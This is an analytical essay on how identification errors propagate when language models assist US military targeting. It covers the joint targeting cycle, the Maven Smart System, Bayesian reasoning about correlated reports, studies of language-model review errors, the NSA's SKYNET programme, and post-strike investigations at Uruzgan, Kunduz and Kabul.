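# Error propagation when language models assist intelligence analysis for lethal targeting

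## How a target is identified, and where language models enter

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and match a weapon to it. Much of the work is identification, in which analysts use scattered observations (a satellite image, an intercepted call, an informant's report) to judge whether a particular person, vehicle or building is a lawful military target. A misidentification occurs when they judge a civilian person or object to be a lawful target. Harm to bystanders near a correctly identified target is a separate problem, and staffs estimate it with separate tools.

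Since late 2024 the main US targeting software has included a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The model can summarise reports, answer questions about them or draft an assessment. If it gets a report wrong, the consequences depend heavily on error propagation, meaning whether later stages keep, enlarge, reduce or remove the mistake. The model might equally find the one report that shows an old judgement to be false, so it is unclear in advance whether language models make misidentification more or less common. No public study has measured the whole chain from first report to strike. The evidence is partial and comes from investigations of real strikes, some military experiments, laboratory tasks on other subjects, and calculations.

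### From a report to a strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, matching weapons to targets, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment afterwards. The phases overlap in practice. Most identification happens in target development, with a last check during execution.

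Intelligence collection comes first. Satellites, drones, intercept stations and human sources produce raw material, and specialists turn it into reports and database entries, which might record that a building is a barracks or that a phone belongs to a particular man. Regional commands keep target databases in peacetime and can give the commander of a new operation a ready list, so a target may rest on a judgement that somebody made years before the war.

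Target development proper starts when an analyst identifies an entity as a potential target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. The US targeting manual has rules for citing sources in the folder, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. So the folder should also record where each statement came from, when somebody made it, and which other statements rest on the same source.

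The entity starts on a list of entities that meet only basic criteria and need further development. Once its folder has enough detail, it moves to a list of candidates. It then goes through two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the entity has the function that the folder attributes to it. In validation, a board asks whether an attack would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that govern when forces may shoot. Those rules can be stricter than the law. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) notes that a government may put some targets off limits for diplomatic reasons.

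Vetting is the check best suited to catching a misidentification, and it is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that a commander thinks run a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have a double use, because they expect that vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. The commander also doesn't have to follow the agencies' answer. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but a building that everyone confidently and wrongly believes to be a barracks looks low-risk, so it may never reach the people most likely to notice the mistake. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the Joint Chiefs' own warning, in their manual, of "negative strategic repercussions" from a failure of due diligence in target development.

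Alongside the target lists, staffs keep a no-strike list of places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. They are supposed to update it continuously, but a protected place is missing from the list if nobody has entered it.

A target that passes validation joins a standing list, but a strike on it must still be proposed through a target nomination. This is a request, with supporting evidence, for the commander to approve the target for attack, and it usually comes from one of the force's components, such as its air or land arm. Staff merge the nominations for a given period into one ranked draft list. Specialists choose weapons and estimate the collateral damage. That estimate covers the target's surroundings and takes its identity as given, so it can be accurate about the neighbours even if the targeted house is misidentified.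 Legal review is not a separate phase. A military lawyer advises the commander and staff on target recommendations and decisions throughout, largely from the same folder.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft list. By this point hardly anyone reads whole folders. They are too long for planners to use, so the Joint Chiefs direct staff to condense each one into a target brief. Summarising was part of targeting well before language models existed, and it is an obvious job to give them.

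### Fixed sites, moving targets and people without names

That sequence describes deliberate targeting, which suits fixed sites that planners can choose in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with people, vehicles and launchers that appear during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to both, but accept that there may be less information on file about a target of opportunity at the time of the strike.

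Moving targets and fixed sites invite different mistakes, because evidence about a moving target is fresh but scarce, while evidence about a fixed site may be plentiful but old. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request image-comparison software to look for changes if they spot an anomaly. Reviewers who have only outdated information have little reason to request it, which partly explains how a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

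The last safeguard before an attack is positive identification. The Joint Chiefs describe it as recognition by sight, electronic signals, and other physics-based techniques. US rules of engagement have usually required "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target is a legitimate military one, without giving that certainty a numerical value. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticise treating this requirement as one fixed threshold, because how sure an attacker must be depends on the circumstances. Physics-based methods are good at telling a tank from a truck, but they are much less help in determining what is happening inside a building or whether a man carrying a box is a courier or a relative.

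When the target is a person, how identification can fail also depends on whether the attacker knows who the person is. In what US officials and journalists have called a personality strike, the attacker has a name and a role in an armed group, and must establish that the figure on the screen is that man. This can fail if the phone used to track him has changed hands or the file on him is wrong. In a signature strike, the attacker has no name and infers hostile status from behaviour, such as repeated visits to a weapons store. This can fail if the behaviour has an innocent explanation and nobody on the attacking side knows enough about the person to think of it.

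Both kinds rely on pattern of life, a record of where a person or vehicle goes, when and with whom. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, gives a fictional example based on technology in use. A man's phone enters a community centre that an army is watching. Software translates his text message as "launching soon", but the analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. A scoring system then uses the man's online contacts, some calls and three trips past a base to rate his likely membership of the enemy force at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirms after getting through part of it.

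The story shows how an early error affects the interpretation of later evidence, though not how often such things happen. About a fifth to a third of the man's social media contacts belong to the opposing army. That seems incriminating after "launching soon", but it would be unremarkable in a town where that army recruits.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. *Civilian person*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out this rule. In a war between states, a civilian is anyone outside the armed forces who is not part of a population rising spontaneously against an invader. A population remains civilian even if fighters live among it. Article 52 has a similar rule on doubt for objects that normally serve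 civilian purposes, such as schools. A war-crimes judgment that the Case Matrix Network reproduces restates the rule on persons.

The United States has never ratified the Protocol, and for years the Defense Department rejected the presumption. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, it quoted both articles but asserted that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign treaties, contains "no legal presumption of civilian status" (Articles of War, *A Commentary on the Amendments*, 2023). In July 2023 the department reversed its position, saying that commanders and other decision-makers "must presume" that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes the new wording and a footnote that warns against reading too much into it.

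The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. When the Department of Defense announced the revision, it said commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Military lawyers disagree about whether the new text changed anything. One of them, Michael Meier, argued that it reflected existing US practice, but Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* questions the evidence for that.

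The Protocol and the American manual have similar rules. Under the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian if doubt remains. Under the manual, that presumption gives way once available information "indicates" a military objective, and the commander is trusted to weigh the information in good faith. Both rules depend on the doubt that the decision-maker actually has. If an analyst wrote "possibly a fighter" and the word "possibly" is missing from the commander's brief, the commander has no doubt to resolve in the man's favour.

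### The parts of the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's targeting and data platform. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces its spread from a first trial with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020, which did not go especially well, to licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran began between those months.

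Maven is better understood as four parts, because they go wrong in different ways. News coverage tends to treat it as a single AI.

Image recognition is the oldest part of Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage with computer vision. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how Palantir later built the rest of the system around it. The image recognition models detect objects in pictures, and they can mistake one object for another or miss it.

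The merged databases combine radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and stored intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that commanders previously had to consult "eight or nine systems". Merging makes contradictions easier to see if somebody looks for them, but it also means that a wrong entry appears on every screen that draws on it.

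In the strike-planning workflow, a user selects a target, and the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit it and proposes routes and munitions. After the attack, the software helps assess the damage. An error in this workflow may lead to the wrong weapon being used, but it mostly keeps whatever identity the target was already assigned.

Anthropic's language model, Claude, joined the platform in late 2024. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that it was an add-on rather than a necessary component, since the data fusion and damage assessment predate language models. The article, which draws on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes Claude as helping to coordinate the other modules and giving the operator a simpler way to use them.

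### What language models reportedly did in 2026

Summarising is the least contested use of language models. Albergotti reported in March 2026 that Claude scanned and summarised relevant documents and that Maven used the results. Answering an operator's queries fits the interface role that Defense One describes.

The role of language models in ranking targets is less clear. The *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with Maven, reported that it provided real-time targeting and prioritisation during a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours; The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the opening of that story. The *Post* also reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Klare writes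 that, with Claude merged in, commanders could generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists after each round of damage reports, all within minutes. Defense One, however, says Claude did not directly make targeting recommendations.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "the system" covers all four parts and a request such as "list the radar stations in this province by importance" could involve a language model in very different ways. The model might only translate the request into a database search, so the list would be as good as the stored records. Or it might read intelligence reports and classify sites as radar stations itself, which adds another source of error. The published reports do not show which of these happened.

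The public record is thinnest on drafting justifications. The closest it comes is a statement by the Brennan Center, a US legal institute, that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether its targeting was legal.

Most of this reporting concerns a model that Maven no longer uses. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

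There are no public figures for how often the models in Maven misstate a report or how often analysts open the original, and no public information on whether each sentence of a summary links to its source. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) observed in March that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have had more direct access to Maven than most researchers, say that classification limits their analysis.

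### Who decides

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense One reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets.

There is no public evidence that a language model has ordered a strike, but the person who approves one sees only what the earlier stages pass along. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, make this argument about decision-support systems, which are software that gathers information and offers recommendations a person may accept or reject. From reports on Israel's systems in Gaza, including Lavender, which rated residents as suspected militants, they conclude that such software increasingly shapes who gets identified and nominated as a target, and can narrow the human role in the decision well before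 anyone approves a strike. Human approval is a check to the extent that the approver could discover errors in the file.

### Where a mistake can enter

Between the first observation and the strike, a mistake can enter or survive at seven points:

1. **The stored record.** A sensor reading, translation or database entry is wrong, or was right once and is now out of date.
2. **The summary.** A shorter version loses a date, a source or a "possibly", or gains a statement that no report contains.
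3. **The inference.** A model or a person draws a conclusion about identity that the evidence does not support.
4. **The analyst.** Someone accepts a wrong machine output, or throws out a correct one.
5. **The structured check.** Vetting, validation or a formal analytic procedure misses the error, or nobody applies it to this target.
6. **The approval.** The commander and the lawyer judge from the file they have, in the time they have.
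7. **The strike.** The crew confirms that the target is in the right place without learning that it is the wrong thing.

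## How probabilities change from one stage to the next

Each stage leaves the next reader with some degree of belief, usually expressed in words rather than numbers, that the subject of the file is a lawful target. Treating that belief as a probability makes it possible to work out when a mistake grows or shrinks. Armed forces don't publish the figures needed for a real calculation, so every number below without a named source is illustrative.

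### Rare targets and accurate tests

Suppose 100,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are fighters whom an army may lawfully attack. The base rate, the share of real targets among everyone under consideration, is one in a thousand. A screening system flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else.

Suppose a system flags 90 fighters and 1% of the 99,900 people who are not fighters, which is 999 people. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%.

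The system flags 90% of fighters, but only 8% of its flags are for fighters. An analyst looking at a flag needs the second figure, which depends on the base rate. If the same system screens 100,000 people and one in ten is a fighter, it produces 9,000 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. A software vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know what population the system screened.

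People often ignore how common something is when they judge evidence for it, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of people who use AI advice, illustrates it with breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) traces the research back to experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in 1973, though it cites later work disputing that the error is universal. Language models can make the same mistake. *CogBias* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, now several generations old, neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better with counts ("90 of 1,089") than with percentages.

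For half the flags in the district to be right, the system could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 others, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. Erbacher (2022), writing at the US Army Research Laboratory, complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers who study computer intrusions still lack a clear idea of what a "low" rate is, two decades after Stefan Axelsson warned them about the problem.

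Requiring many suspicious signs before flagging anyone helps less than one would expect, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as visits to particular places, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But an innocent person matches about 5 of the 1,000 on average, and some match 15 or more. A system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 would therefore flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

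Pollanen also shows that unequal exposure greatly affects an innocent person's risk of being flagged. By the same formula, if their chance of matching each attribute is 1% instead of 0.5%, perhaps because they drive for a living, their chance of being flagged rises more than 300-fold, to about 8%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The next steps are easier to calculate with odds. The odds that someone is a target are the probability that they are, divided by the probability that they are not. Among the flagged people in the district, the odds are 90 to 999, or about 0.09. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%.

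Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is a target than if not. For the screening system it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Before anyone is flagged, the odds that a person in the district is a target are 100 to 99,900. Multiplying these odds by 90 gives the odds for a flagged person, 0.09, which matches the result from counting people.

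Suppose an informant then reports that one of the flagged people belongs to an armed group. The informant does not know about the flag and is 20 times as likely to make such a report about a fighter as about anyone else. The odds that the person is a fighter rise to 0.09 × 20, or about 1.8, and the probability rises from 8% to about 64%. More than a third of the people in this position would still be civilians. A second independent report of the same strength would raise the probability to about 97%.

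Evidence can also lower the probability. *Split the Labor* (2026), which uses a version of this rule to combine the outputs of several sources, adds one term per source on a logarithmic scale, and a source that reports nothing contributes a negative term. So if a unit that would normally have recorded military activity at a site recorded none, that lowers the probability that the site is military. Suppose that surveillance would show children arriving each morning at 40% of schools but only 2% of barracks. Seeing them has a likelihood ratio of 1/20, which cancels the informant's report. The probability falls from 64% back to 8%, so a summary that omits the children does as much harm as one that invents an informant's report.

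Small changes in wording matter for the same reason. If the informant said that the man was "possibly" a fighter, the ratio might be 3, because people say "possibly" about plenty of civilians. The correct probability is then about 21%. If a summary replaces "possibly" with "is", its reader will apply the ratio of 20 and get 64%, which is about three times too high even if the arithmetic is correct. A later section covers measurements of how often language models drop such words.

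### Counting one report twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense that once we know whether the man is a fighter, the first report gives no further clue to what the second will contain. Reports in intelligence files are often not independent. Suppose the "informant" report turns out to be a partner service's write-up of the original flag. Its correct likelihood ratio is 1, because the partner would have written it whether or not the flag was right. A reader who treats it as independent evidence raises the probability from 8% to 64%, and a second such write-up raises it to 97%, when it should have stayed at 8%.

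Most real cases lie somewhere between a copy and a separate observation. Two analysts might study different images from the same satellite pass, for example. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a bell curve with equal spread: *k* sources are worth

> *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It runs from 0 for fully separate errors to 1 for copies. If ρ is 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7. As *k* grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no pile of reports, however tall, is ever worth more than two independent ones. This is a strong reason to doubt a file that impresses by its thickness.

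Shao and colleagues tested whether language models account for dependence between reports. In their laboratory task, two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report was correct 65% of the time. The prompt stated exactly how dependent the reports were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct answer almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, treated three exact copies as if they were worth 2.9 separate reports. The researchers also tried the common fix of telling the model to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction and became less accurate because they discarded useful evidence.

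So the strongest models can do the calculation if someone tells them how the reports depend on each other. But an intelligence file doesn't include a value for that dependence, ρ. At best it includes provenance, the record of sources that a target folder should contain.

Without a record of where each report came from, repetition alone can be persuasive. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, also a small model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the reports were all reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted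 76% of the claims with three copies and none when the note was added. These are older models and the news was made up, but the results suggest that labelling the source works only if the model or person reading the label acts on it.

Metales and colleagues also found something that seems to me the more serious problem for intelligence work.

Their software for spotting copies, which compared the wording of articles, caught 92% of reprints that had gone through ordinary newspaper editing, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded. If a language model restates one intercept in three different products, analysts can't rely on comparing the text to discover that the products share an origin. A second test, which checks whether a later report adds any new names, recognised most of the machine rewrites but only 17% of the copies that journalists had reworked.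 Because neither test reliably caught both kinds of copy, each statement has to keep a link to its original source from the start.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Review is supposed to remove wrong nominations before anyone approves a strike. Let *N* be the number of nominations, *e* the share that are wrong, and *m₁* and *m₂* the shares of wrong nominations that the first and second reviewers miss. If the reviewers are independent, then

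> wrong nominations that survive = *N* × *e* × *m₁* × *m₂*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations (5%) are wrong. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the errors independently, 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8 get through. If the second reviewer only repeats the first one's judgement, 20 get through. Every file has two signatures in both cases, so the paperwork looks the same.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they work separately. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong nominations have a visible flaw in the file, and the other 20 rest on an outdated database entry that looks fine. Every competent reviewer catches the 30 and misses the 20. Each reviewer therefore has a catch rate of 60%, but 20 wrong nominations remain whether there are two reviewers or ten. Only someone with information from outside the file can reduce that number.

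Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured this kind of overlap between language models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Korean-language material, including code and tutorials, that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors, and a second session found only 8 more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it found 29 more, so the mixed pair missed 65 errors. If the two models had missed errors independently, the pair would have missed about 54.

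Using a different model helped, but less than the multiplication suggests. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from using different models, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. An earlier paper by Song, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found that a second review works better in a fresh session than in the same one.

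Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three AI agents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a document collection or an earlier tool. In a targeting platform where every module reads the same merged database, the modules are likely to share both documents and earlier tools by design.

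### When an extra machine step does harm

A step that corrects some mistakes can also introduce new ones. Let *e* again be the share of assessments that are wrong before the step, *r* the share of those that it corrects, and *a* the share of correct assessments that it spoils. Out of *N* assessments, *N* × *e* are wrong and the step fixes *N* × *e* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *e*) are right, and it spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *a* of those. The number of assessments cancels, so the step reduces errors only if

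> *e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *a*

If 5% of 1,000 assessments are wrong, a step that corrects 40% of the wrong ones fixes 20. The step increases the total number of errors if it also makes more than 20 of the 950 correct assessments wrong, or about 2.1% of them.

This test is harder to pass when the existing work is better. If 30% of the assessments were wrong, the same step could spoil up to 17% of the correct ones and still break even. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and shows that when 95% of the work is already right, the correction rate must be more than 19 times the spoiling rate for the step to help. So a tool that improves the output of a rushed, inexperienced cell might worsen that of a careful one.

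Reitich's experiments show that the harmful case is easy to produce, at least with small models on school-style arithmetic. Llama 3.2 alone solved 83.8% of 500 problems. When it also saw a worked solution by Mistral, a weaker model on this task, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers, about 40%, but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 broke 28 of 357 working programs when asked to revise them, and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. Current models would presumably do better on these tasks, but nobody has published *r* or *a* for any model on targeting assessments.

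The condition also counts every error equally, although missing a fighter and misidentifying a civilian are very different errors in targeting. If the step can only remove names from a list of nominations, it can't directly create a misidentification, but it can remove real targets. If it rereads the files of the whole district and can also add names, even a low rate of wrong additions can cancel its corrections. Of the 99,900 people who are not fighters, the first system wrongly flagged 999 and correctly passed over 98,901. Clearing 40% of the 999 removes about 400 misidentifications, but wrongly adding just 0.4% of the 98,901 creates about 400 new ones.

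This makes a language model used to find reasons to reject a nomination much safer than one used to find new nominations, even if the two are equally accurate.

### SKYNET

The closest thing to a public case with real figures is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that predates language models. The Intercept (2015) revealed it from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NSA analysts wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from phone records alone, using travel, calling habits and other pattern-of-life signs.

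NSA slides from June 2012, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe how analysts tested classifiers for identifying couriers by their phones. The analysts had phone identifiers for seven known couriers. They left out each courier in turn, trained a classifier on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could identify the one left out. When the threshold was set to miss half the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Adding training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" lowered that rate to 0.008%. The analysts then ran the classifiers on about 55 million phones.

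Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 false alarms. At the improved rate, the figure is 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 1,000, the classifier would catch 500. About 0.5% of its flags would be right at the first rate, and about 10% at the second. Most flags would be wrong despite likelihood ratios of roughly 280 and 6,250, because couriers are so rare.

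The false-alarm rates are uncertain because 0.008% of a 100,000-phone test set is only eight phones, and because the analysts assumed that none of the randomly chosen phones belonged to a courier. The original miss rate is based on only seven people. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. That objection only partly applies, since the slides show that the analysts held out each known courier. Ball told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

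The bigger dispute is about what the NSA did with the results. Ars Technica suggested that the programme might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people who then died in drone strikes. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) called the mistake the base-rate fallacy, but acknowledged that the slides might show only a small part of the story. Several facts support that caution. Popular Science put the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, so the government can't have been treating 99,000 flags as a strike list. The analysts called their results preliminary, and they examined the 500 highest-scoring phones rather than everything above a threshold. Couriers are also valuable as leads to other people, which is how the CIA found Osama bin Laden. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*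 argues that such analysis was much more likely one input among several. In that case, the weak flag would still matter to the extent that analysts relied on it alongside their other evidence.

Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected in a random selection. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it is some evidence of that. But if the agency had originally chosen those 21 partly for their travel or contacts, the classifier was reproducing the agency's earlier judgements, whether or not they were right.

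The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, and the NSA declined to explain the label. The classifier arguably did detect courier-like behaviour, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels and makes calls much as a courier does. The ratio of 6,250 compares couriers with random phone users. For the same phone records, the ratio between a courier and a journalist on that beat may be close to 1, in which case the records are of little use for distinguishing them.

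Zaidan also already had a number in the US terrorist watch-list database. The slides give no basis for that entry. If it was based on the same meetings and journeys that produced the high score, an analyst who took the score as confirming the entry would have counted the same evidence twice.

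## What post-strike investigations found, and what they miss

The SKYNET slides end with a list of phones. Post-strike investigations start with people who turned out to be civilians and work back to the moment when somebody judged them to be a target. Three US investigations give enough detail to identify that moment. All three strikes were in Afghanistan, before the Maven Smart System had a language model, so they are a baseline for the mistakes people made without one.

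### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were searching for insurgents around the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. A Predator drone crew spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles away, the Southeast Missourian reported. The ground commander came to believe the vehicles held insurgents and ordered a strike, and US helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

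Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' detailed reconstruction of the strike, *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and parents taking children to see relatives.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered Army Major General Timothy McHale to investigate. McHale took testimony from people at many points in the operation, including the commander of a gunship that had left the area just after 5:30 that morning. The public received a redacted summary in May 2010.

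The ground commander depended on a long chain of people. A drone crew at an Air Force base in Nevada followed the vehicles, as did screeners in Florida, analysts who report what they see in drone video. An air controller relayed messages between the drone crew and the ground commander. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack, so the convoy looked like reinforcements. Three vehicles on a main road are weak evidence of an attack, since convoys use main roads on ordinary days, but the intercepts made them seem like strong evidence.

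The people watching also had a reason to look for hostile signs in particular, because they needed positive identification (PID) before any attack could start. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the air controller telling the others that "we really need PID". The ground commander then thought the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait, which gave everyone more time to notice that the passengers were civilians. Somebody did notice two children near the vehicles.

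The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) describes how the Predator crew led the man who ordered the strike to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes McHale as writing that information that the convoy was anything else "was ignored or downplayed". The presence of two children was strong evidence against an attacking force, and the misidentification was effectively final once the crew's report left them out.

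McHale called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", and most headlines blamed the crew. He also blamed the command posts, which had not given the ground commander evidence and analysis about the vehicles. The US Air Force (2010) stressed that ground forces, air crews and operations centres had all failed. It had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but McHale's findings support it on this point, since any one of several people could have passed on the doubt about the vehicles.

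### Kunduz, October 2015

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders trauma hospital in Kunduz. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports 42 deaths.

This is the best documented of the three strikes. CENTCOM, the US command responsible for Afghanistan, released the investigation file. According to CENTCOM (2016), three generals from outside the country led the inquiry with more than a dozen specialists. They visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including people who had been inside, and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence.

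The investigators found that the gunship's intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres from the hospital, but the crew mistook the hospital for that site. Both the crew and the ground commander then believed that the aircraft was firing at the right place, so neither had reason to question the other. The investigators blamed human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures, as well as fatigue and the pace of operations.

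The US military already had the Kunduz hospital's coordinates, which would have prevented the attack. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the charity that ran the hospital had given them to US commanders well beforehand, and that its officials called and emailed commanders frantically during the attack. The attack lasted 30 minutes according to that article and more than an hour according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, long enough either way for a message to get through.

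In Uruzgan, someone watching the target saw evidence against the identification. The Kunduz crew had no such doubt, and the decisive evidence was in a database elsewhere. The military's fix confirms that the problem was getting that evidence to the crew. CENTCOM said aircraft systems in Afghanistan would now carry the no-strike list from take-off, so that crews would rely less on messages sent after launch.

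The commander of US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM did not call the attack a war crime, reasoning that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members faced disciplinary or administrative action. Doctors Without Borders (2016) received a two-hour briefing the day before publication and said many of its questions remained open.

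### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, as US forces withdrew from Kabul, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine of his relatives, including seven children, the youngest aged two. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a righteous strike", as Coffee or Die recounts. On 17 September the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the intelligence about an imminent attack had been flawed.

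The defence secretary then asked the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, to review the strike. Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The team also reviewed the surveillance video. The full review is classified, so the public has only a one-page summary and Said's answers at a press conference. Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the strike.

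US forces had intelligence about a coming attack and followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours. Said blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes), along with errors in execution and communication failures. A military official told Army Times (2021) that the troops were too quick to decide that what they saw matched the intelligence. They therefore became committed to the mistake early, when they linked the car to the reported threat.

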